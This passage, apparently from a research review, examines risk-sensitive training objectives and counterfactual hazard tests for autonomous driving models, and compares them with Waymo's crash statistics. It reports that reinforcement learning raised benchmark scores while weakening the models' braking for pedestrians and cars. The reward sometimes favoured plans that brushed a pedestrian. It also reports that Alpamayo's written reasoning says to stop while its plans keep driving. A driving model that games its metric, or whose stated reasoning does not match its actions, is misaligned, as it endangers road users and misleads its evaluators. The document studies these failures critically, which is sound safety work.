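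It is unclear how much of the 4.5-point gap is due to CVaR, because the CVaR policy also had five critics instead of one. Violation rates also varied between runs of the same method, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points for the single quantile critic on mixed routes, which is larger than the gap. And since the violation rates are below 25%, much of CVaR's effect over a whole drive should resemble that of a collision penalty four times as large, which Li and colleagues did not test.

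The adaptive filter halved the remaining violations. The fixed filter did about as well on mixed routes and better on dense left turns, but only because the car got stuck in more than 86% of drives in both tests. CVaR can also make a policy too cautious. When Li and colleagues lowered α to 10%, the policy treated ordinary situations as hazardous and tended to freeze. Violations were more common at 100%, where CVaR is the plain average, so they chose 25% as a compromise.

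### A robot in a moving crowd

The best α may depend on the situation, so *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy choose α as the robot drives. The simulated wheeled robot crosses a 12-metre square among 20 moving obstacles that don't avoid it and sometimes veer left or right. Ten times a second, the policy proposes a movement, an α for each of the three nearest obstacles and an extra safety distance. A safety layer then changes the proposed movement as little as possible so that it meets a CVaR condition for each obstacle.

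The condition applies to a safety margin that depends on the distance to the obstacle and how fast that distance is changing. If the margin is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its CVaR is μ − kσ, where k depends only on α. The layer requires this CVaR to be at least zero. Since k is 0.80 at α = 50% and 2.06 at α = 5%, a smaller α requires a larger margin. The three values of α must add up to 50%, so if the policy lowers α to be more careful about one obstacle, it has to raise α for another.

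The safety layer is part of both training and the final controller, so the policy learns to make proposals that work with it. The results come from 500 test runs per method.

| Method | Collisions (%) | Travel time of successful runs (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed CVaR filter, no learning | 45.4 | 6.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.8 | 6.2 |
| The same, with a CVaR filter added afterwards | 35.0 | 6.8 |
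| Safety layer in training, obstacle motion treated as certain | 16.2 | 6.5 |
| Safety layer in training, adjustable CVaR | 2.6 | 6.9 |

Adding a CVaR filter to a finished policy helped a little, and training with a safety layer helped much more. In a separate comparison, the collision rate was 14.4% with a fixed α and safety distance, and 2.6% when the policy could adjust both.

The travel times are less clear, because that separate comparison lists 14.4 seconds for the adjustable system instead of 6.9, with the same 2.6% collision rate. In the same comparison, reinforcement learning without the layer took 6.4 seconds and collided in 19.6% of runs. If 14.4 seconds is right, the robot avoids collisions partly by taking more than twice as long as it does without the layer.

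The simulator also gave the safety layer the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements, which a real robot would have to estimate. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of staying safe, but with their settings it is close to zero. If the robot divides its 50% equally among three obstacles, the bound allows a failure probability of about 20% at each step, which guarantees only about a one-in-five-million chance of staying safe over the 69 steps of a 6.9-second run. Guaranteeing 95% would require a failure probability below 0.08% per step. The low collision rate was therefore observed in the experiments and does not follow from the proof.

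### Ranking plans without retraining the planner

CVaR can also influence driving without changing how a planner learns to produce paths. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, leave the path generator of an existing planner, DrivoR, as it is and replace the part that chooses among its 64 candidate paths. A new network imagines four possible futures for each path, predicts ten quantiles of the outcome, and ranks the paths by

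mean − 0.5 × (mean − CVaR) − 0.1 × standard deviation across the futures

with α at 20%. Leaving out the last term, a path with a mean of 0.90 and a CVaR of 0.40 scores 0.65. One with a mean of 0.85 and a CVaR of 0.80 scores 0.825, so the car takes the second.

On NAVSIM, the collision score rose from 98.9 to 99.5, equivalent to a drop from roughly 134 collisions to 61 in 12,146 scenes. Progress fell slightly, from 89.1 to 88.7. In HUGSIM's closed-loop test, the overall score rose from 35.7 to 39.5, while the share of the route completed was almost unchanged, at 49.8% and then 50.1%.

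Most of this improvement came from predicting how each path would turn out, and little came from the risk-sensitive ranking. When Zhao and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time, the version with everything except the ranking already had a collision score of 99.3 and a PDM Score of 93.9. Adding the ranking raised these to 99.5 and 94.2.

Four futures also approximate the tail of the outcome distribution only coarsely. Each one counts for a quarter of the training target, however likely it is, so the worst 20% is the worst of the four. The ranking therefore gives a 1-in-1,000 disaster the weight of a 1-in-4 event if one of the four futures contains it, and no weight otherwise.

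### Risks that the data do not show

CVaR accounts for randomness with known probabilities, but not for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. CVaR at 5% equals the highest average cost obtainable by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 20 while keeping the total at 100%. If a policy's estimate of the crash probability is zero, it stays zero after this multiplication, so the crash has no effect on CVaR.

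*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequence in a small driving task on a grid. A short route of 8 steps passes through three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so 27% of drives along it end in a crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps. The short route has the higher expected reward, 20.4 compared with the detour's 14. Each agent plans from a table of how often cars entered each cell and how often they crashed there, without a neural network.

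The first agent maximises the average reward and usually takes the short route. The second minimises CVaR at α = 10%, using the observed crash rate as if it were the true one. It takes the detour when the records contain many visits to the hazardous cells, but often drives straight into the hazard when they contain few. With eight visits to a cell, there is a 43% chance that the records contain no crash there, and the agent then treats the cell as perfectly safe.

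The third agent also minimises CVaR, but over a credal set, which is the range of crash probabilities that fit the records reasonably well. If a cell has no recorded crashes, the top of the range is 85% after one visit, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. The agent plans for the probabilities in the range that make its plan look worst. It never crashed, however few visits the records contained. With few visits, it avoided the short route because the records left the hazard too uncertain, and with more visits because they showed that the risk was high.

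This caution works only if the agent knows a safe alternative well. The records contained 1,000 crash-free visits to every ordinary cell, yet the worst-case chance of a crash somewhere on the detour was still 4.6%. With only 20 visits per cell, the same calculation would give about 91%, and the detour would look very dangerous too.

A learned driving policy has no such table, and its critic may produce a confident estimate for a situation that was rare in training. Li and colleagues' five critics partly address this, because their estimates tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations. But the policy learns from the average of the five CVaR estimates, so these differences only make the filter more conservative. If none of the critics has learned to recognise a hazard, all five may rate it as safe.

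## Whether trained driving models react to hazards

A planner can score well on collision avoidance because it reacts to obstacles, or only because few obstacles blocked its path during the test. NAVSIM leaves out scenes in which the human drove badly, so a plan that stays close to the recorded path will rarely hit anything, even if the planner would not react to a pedestrian standing in front of the car.

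A counterfactual test can distinguish between these explanations. Researchers add or remove one hazard, leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and compare the model's plans for the two versions.

### Pedestrians and cars placed in the car's path

*ReactBench-AD* applies this test to six models. Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive build on language models that accept images, while DriveWAM and SimWAM build on models that generate video. The test uses 3,228 NAVSIM scenes and 1,045 clips from NVIDIA's public driving data, with the car moving at 5 to 40 km/h. Separate copies of each scene add a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car. The added object appears where the recorded car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later, so a car that followed the recording would hit it. The copies differ from the original only in the pixels of the object and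 its shadow.

Avoiding the object often takes only gentle braking. A car at a steady speed v that would reach the object in τ seconds has a gap of vτ, so the deceleration it needs is

v² / (2vτ) = v / (2τ)

With two seconds to go, a car must brake at 1.4 m/s² to avoid a collision at 20 km/h and at 2.8 m/s² at 40 km/h. With half a second to go, a car at 40 km/h would need 11 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² the researchers assume a car can reach on a dry road. These unavoidable collisions occurred only in the half-second case, and leaving them out changed the results by at most 0.2 percentage points.

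A plan counts as safe if it causes no at-fault collision and, on NAVSIM, also stays on the road. The researchers score both plans in the scene that contains the object:

gain = safe plans with the object visible − safe plans without it visible

On NAVSIM, with a standing pedestrian visible two seconds away, 22.7% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were safe. Of the plans it made without the pedestrian, 5.1% would have been safe anyway, so seeing the pedestrian produced a gain of 17.6 points. The table lists these gains, in percentage points, for objects two seconds away.

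| Model | Source of scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
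| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Four of the six models barely benefited from having the object in view. The Alpamayo models did much better, and their NAVSIM results probably understate their ability, because they received images from fewer cameras there than in training, and the images were more widely spaced. But 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe even in the best case, a pedestrian standing two seconds away in NVIDIA's scenes.

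A plan that brakes too little to avoid a collision can still make it milder. Among cases where both plans hit something, the four weaker models lowered the speed at contact by less than 2 km/h. Alpamayo 1.5 lowered it by up to 10 km/h, from 20.8 to 10.5 km/h for a standing pedestrian 1.5 seconds away. On the German fatality curve, that reduces the pedestrian's risk of death from about 0.65% to 0.26%, a benefit that a count of collisions would not show. At the other extreme, a crossing pedestrian moved AutoVLA's plan by less than 5 centimetres on average in 35% of cases.

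The models might have failed to recognise the inserted objects, which are not fully photorealistic, but a standard object detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The researchers also tested the three models that use a single image on 308 real scenes with a stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead. They changed only the speed and past path given to the models, so that the car appeared to be approaching the stationary vehicle. With 1.5 seconds left before a collision, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough. Poor rendering therefore cannot be the main reason these three models failed.

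### Models that mention the hazard and keep driving

When the researchers inserted a pedestrian into NVIDIA's scenes, the Alpamayo models' written reasoning usually changed to an instruction to slow down or stop for the pedestrian, but most plans still did not brake enough. Replacing the text with an order to stop immediately raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, and more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, no replacement text changed the share by more than 2.6 points.

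When a stationary car was inserted into the scene, Alpamayo 1.5 described it as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%, perhaps because vehicles ahead are usually moving in the models' training data.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, examined what Alpamayo 1.5's plans depend on. They placed obstacles on the road in CARLA and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal image features. The classifier detected obstacles with almost perfect accuracy. Yet when the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away, the model's planned path ran into it in every scene. At 8 metres, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

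In a separate test on ordinary driving clips, removing the car's past motion from the input changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Any sensible plan depends on the car's current speed, so this result alone does not show a fault. The obstacle tests are stronger evidence because the speed stays the same and only the hazard changes.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) explains how training can produce a model that keeps its speed when something ahead stops. In ordinary driving, a car's current speed predicts most of its future speed, so a model can get a low imitation loss by copying the current speed. Moments when something ahead stops are too rare for the model's errors in them to raise the average loss much.

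*ReactBench-AD* scores a single plan, so it gives no credit to a model that would brake when it replans a moment later. Cercola and colleagues therefore ran Alpamayo 1.5 in closed loop through 24 reconstructed real scenes with a stationary car added 40 metres ahead. Front collisions occurred in about one in four drives without the added car and about four in five with it. Braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² when the model had to act would have been enough to avoid a collision.

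In another test, they stopped a car that was already driving ahead instead of adding one. In 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car, it slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13. The model never hit the same car when it kept moving.

The model can plan a stop. Cercola and colleagues left its parameters unchanged but added a term that pushed each path away from the obstacle as the motion generator produced it. When the term used the obstacle's exact position, it eliminated contact in all 24 must-brake scenes. The term works like a collision penalty applied while driving instead of during training. Its success shows that the model is missing a step between detecting the hazard and choosing the speed.

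Other planners also have problems in closed loop. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that the average driving score of seven models fell from 88.8 to 47.4 when realistic pedestrians moved into conflict with the car. This drop overstates the increase in collisions because a crash also forfeits the rest of the route. The collision score fell by 12.9 points and route completion by 36.6.

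### Higher scores, weaker reactions

The developers of ReCogDrive and SimWAM released their models from each stage of training, so *ReactBench-AD* could track how reactions changed. The table covers the 1,762 NAVSIM scenes where the car was moving below 20 km/h and the object was two seconds away. Gains are in percentage points.

| Model | Latest training stage | PDM Score | Gain, crossing pedestrian | Gain, standing pedestrian | Gain, stationary car |
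|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | Language model trained on driving tasks | 84.1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| ReCogDrive | Imitation | 86.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ReCogDrive | Reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | Imitation | 90.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| SimWAM | Reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

Every training stage raised the PDM Score and weakened the models' reactions to hazards. The largest drop, between ReCogDrive's first two stages, may have another cause, because the part of the model that outputs the path also changed. The drops during reinforcement learning were smaller. After it, ReCogDrive reacted to stationary cars in 28 fewer scenes and SimWAM in 35 fewer.

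The reinforcement-learning stage used the PDM Score, which penalises collisions heavily, as its reward. This did not teach the models to brake for hazards, and it may have made them slightly worse at it. The training scenes are a likely reason. If almost none of them requires hard braking, a model can raise its average score by making more progress and staying on the road, and ignoring a blocked path barely lowers that average.

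### Why the reward could not teach braking

The researchers tested whether adding hazardous scenes to reinforcement learning could be a remedy. They took ReCogDrive after imitation learning, before any reinforcement learning, and had it propose groups of plans for 300 edited scenes. This kind of reinforcement learning makes a plan more likely only if it scores above its group's average.

If every plan in a group hits the pedestrian, all of them score zero and the model learns nothing from the scene. This usually happened. With eight plans per group, the scores differed in only 38 of the 300 scenes, and training would have reinforced a safe plan in only one of those. With 32 plans per group, the scores differed in 79 scenes, and training would have reinforced a safe plan in four. For stationary cars, the scores never differed at either group size.

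In most scenes where the scores did differ, the reward favoured an unsafe plan, for two reasons. First, the PDM Score evaluates the path that a simulated controller drives, which can miss a pedestrian even when the planned path goes straight through them. Second, it does not count many sideways contacts, whereas *ReactBench-AD* counts any sideways contact with a pedestrian while the car is moving. Suppose seven plans score zero and the eighth scores 0.8 because the simulated car only brushes the pedestrian's side. The average is 0.1, so the eighth plan has an advantage of 0.7, and training makes driving into the pedestrian more likely.

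These results apply to one reward and one starting model. If three plans hit a pedestrian at 20, 18 and 12 km/h, the PDM Score gives all of them zero. A penalty graded by injury would favour the slowest, and repeated updates might eventually teach the model to stop, but the researchers did not try such a reward.

### Teaching a model to brake with edited scenes

They instead wrote the correct response into the training data. For each hazardous scene, they kept the recorded path but changed the speed so that the car would stop one metre before the object:

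a = min( v² / (2s), 8 m/s² )

Here v is the car's speed and s is the distance to the stopping point. If the car is travelling at 8 m/s and the object is 12 metres ahead, s is 11 metres and the deceleration is 2.9 m/s². The target path covers 6.5 metres in the first second and 10.2 metres in the first two, and the car stops after 2.75 seconds.

Training on hazards alone might have taught the model to brake for any inserted object, so the researchers also made an equal number of harmless scenes. In these, they placed the same kinds of objects beside the path and kept the human's recorded driving as the target. They also added the same number of unedited scenes. They trained only the part of ReCogDrive that generates the path, using its ordinary imitation loss for 276 updates.

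| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe plans, edited NAVSIM scenes (points) | 0.5 | 41.4 |
| Gain in safe plans, inserted animals (points) | 0.1 | 28.1 |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles (%) | 6.8 | 54.2 |
| PDM Score, ordinary scenes | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Progress, ordinary scenes | 80.6 | 79.3 |

The figures for hazards average over all four distances. The model also braked for animals, which the added training scenes did not contain, and for vehicles in unedited images, so it had not just learned to brake for pasted-in objects. It did not become much more cautious in ordinary driving, since only 0.9% of its plans in scenes without an inserted object were at least 20% shorter than before. But more than half of its plans in the edited scenes were still unsafe, and the researchers did not test the retrained model in closed loop.

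The model learned to brake with the same loss, which favours changing the data over changing the objective. But the two are hard to separate here, because the researchers put a safety requirement, that the car stop one metre before the object, into the target paths instead of the loss. They also did not train a model on the same scenes with a collision penalty in place of the new targets. The experiment does show that the loss could not teach braking until the data contained situations that required it. A collision penalty would have the same problem, as it did with ChauffeurNet.

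### Removing pedestrians and inserting other hazards

Two other studies from 2026 ran similar tests on partly different models. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from real images. They gave six models 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path, at the recorded speed and at 4 and 8 m/s. In 787 cases, a model's plan without the pedestrian in the image came within a metre of where the pedestrian actually walked. With the pedestrian restored, the model genuinely avoided them in 15 of those cases (1.9%).

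A plan counted as avoidance only if it moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance. A lower threshold would probably not change the conclusion, because the median gain in clearance was at most 3 centimetres for every model. The artificial speeds are a greater concern. The recorded car was standing still in most scenes, so a speed of 8 m/s contradicts the images for models that receive several successive ones. At the recorded speeds, only 53 cases required a reaction, and one model avoided the pedestrian in one of them.

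Yang and colleagues also compared how far the models planned to drive in scenes from nuScenes. In the collision figures below, the speed is 8 m/s and a collision means contact with the pedestrian's recorded path.

| Model | Planned distance relative to human | Collisions, pedestrian visible (%) | Collisions, pedestrian erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
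| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5 | 36.6 |

Erasing the pedestrian hardly changed the collision rates. DiffusionDrive rarely collided, mainly because it planned to drive only half as far as the human driver, so training it to drive further could make it collide more often. Distance doesn't fully explain the collision rates, since Alpamayo 1.5 planned to drive further than AutoVLA and collided about a third as often, although on a smaller set of frames. SimLingo was trained in simulation, so some of its collisions may come from differences between simulated and real images.

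Darkening the images to resemble night moved every model's plan two to four times as far as erasing the pedestrian did. A large change in a plan therefore does not by itself show that a model has reacted to a hazard.

In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hazards by using an image-editing model to add 21 kinds, including emerging pedestrians, blocked lanes and collapsed road surfaces, to nuScenes scenes. Across 3,181 edited scenes, the seven planners tested drove into the hazard region in 78% to 92% of cases. Impromptu VLA's plans changed the most, by 2.2 metres on average, but it still entered the region 79% of the time. DrivoR performed worst, although its collision score on NAVSIM is 98.9 out of 100.

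Luo and colleagues do not report how often plans made without the hazard would have entered the same region, so their figures do not show how much seeing the hazard improved the plans. For signals and rights of way, the region marks where the car should not go, and entering it does not necessarily cause a crash.

All three studies found that most plans remained unsafe when something blocked the way, and that ordinary benchmark scores did little to reveal this. AutoVLA, the only model in all three, gained at most 3.3 points in *ReactBench-AD*, showed almost no response in Yang and colleagues' tests, and entered 82% of the hazard regions in *ExceptionDrive*. It also ranked first in Yang and colleagues' comparison on version 2 of the NAVSIM score over all 783 Singapore scenes, but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby.

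The studies disagree about Alpamayo 1.5. Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit from having the pedestrian in view, while *ReactBench-AD* found gains of up to 36 points. Yang and colleagues scored only the first 2.5 seconds of each plan, which leaves less time for braking to make a difference than the four seconds scored in *ReactBench-AD*. The largest gains in *ReactBench-AD* also came on NVIDIA's own driving data, with the cameras the model was designed for.

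### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo's driverless taxis have a far better crash record than these tests of research models might suggest. Waymo compares their crash rates over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of average human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death. At the human rate, they would have been in about 58.

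The reduction varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common and those involving pedestrians 93% less common, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less common. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault and excludes freeways. It also relies on an estimate that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, a share that may differ between cities.

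An independent study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines* (2026), supports this. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting only those, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

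The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco. Waymo's comparison shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, the largest reduction among its three biggest markets. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found a 35% reduction in the city, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. The studies count different crashes over different periods, and reporting habits could also matter. If San Francisco drivers report fewer of their minor crashes, the institute's human crash rate for the city would be too low, and Waymo's advantage would look smaller than it is.

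Both studies support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the roads they use, but neither shows that a training objective is the reason. A fleet's crash rate depends on its sensors, maps, software, maintenance and choice of roads, as well as on any runtime checks that override a bad plan. If these safeguards already catch most mistakes, the crash rate could be low even with a poorly chosen objective, and a better objective could make little difference to it.

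Comparing a fleet before and after a change of objective would also take a lot of driving. Suppose a new objective cut Waymo's injury crashes by 10%, from 0.67 to 0.60 per million miles. An 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level would require each version to drive about 2.2 billion miles, eight times the whole record so far. If the new objective halved the rate, each version would need about 70 million miles. The two versions would have to drive at the same time in the same places, because otherwise new sensors, new cities or changes in traffic could account for the difference.

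Developers' public accounts do not fill this gap. Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a model of how a careful and competent human avoids a crash by braking, swerving or anticipating danger, and uses it as a standard for assessing its cars. The announcement does not give the objective used to train the cars or a comparison of training objectives. Lu and colleagues at Waymo published such a comparison in 2022, but for research policies in simulation. NVIDIA has released the trained parameters of Alpamayo 1 but, according to KE:SAI, not its full training data or recipe.

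### A test that would isolate the objective

A fair test would start from one model and one set of recordings and change only the objective. Because hazards in the data matter so much, it should also vary them separately:

| | Ordinary recordings | Recordings plus hazardous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation loss | A | B |
| Imitation loss plus collision term | C | D |

The difference between A and C is the effect of the collision term on ordinary data, and the difference between B and D is its effect on data that contain hazards. If the term helps only in the second comparison, it works only when the data contain hazards. All four versions should start from the same parameters and use the same amount of computing, including tuning. B and D must also have the same target paths, or differences in the labels could explain the result.

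The comparison should also control for speed, because a policy can reduce its collisions by driving slowly. Researchers could train C and D with several penalty weights, plot collisions against progress in ordinary traffic, and compare versions that make equal progress. They could check for needless braking by using copies of the hazardous scenes with the object moved harmlessly beside the road. The tests should run in closed loop with traffic that can react, and should measure both collisions and injuries, using an injury curve that was not used in training.

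Each version also needs several training runs. Suppose the collision rate in hazardous scenes varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the collision term lowers the rate by 5 points on average. With one run per version, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so a 5-point improvement could easily be luck, no matter how many scenes the test contains. With five runs per version, the standard error falls to 1.9 points.

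An 80% chance of detecting a fall in collisions from 20% to 15% requires about 900 independent hazardous scenes per version. Yang and colleagues estimate that establishing whether a model responds to pedestrians at all takes from 57 to more than 1,300 frames, depending on the model.

Such an experiment is now practical. KE:SAI's open recipe trains a camera-based policy with 68 million parameters on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, and takes less than a day on one machine with eight GPUs. The policy outperforms Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, the closed-loop simulator in which Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5. Training each of the four versions five times would take less than three weeks on that machine if only one penalty weight were tested, and each additional weight would add about ten days.
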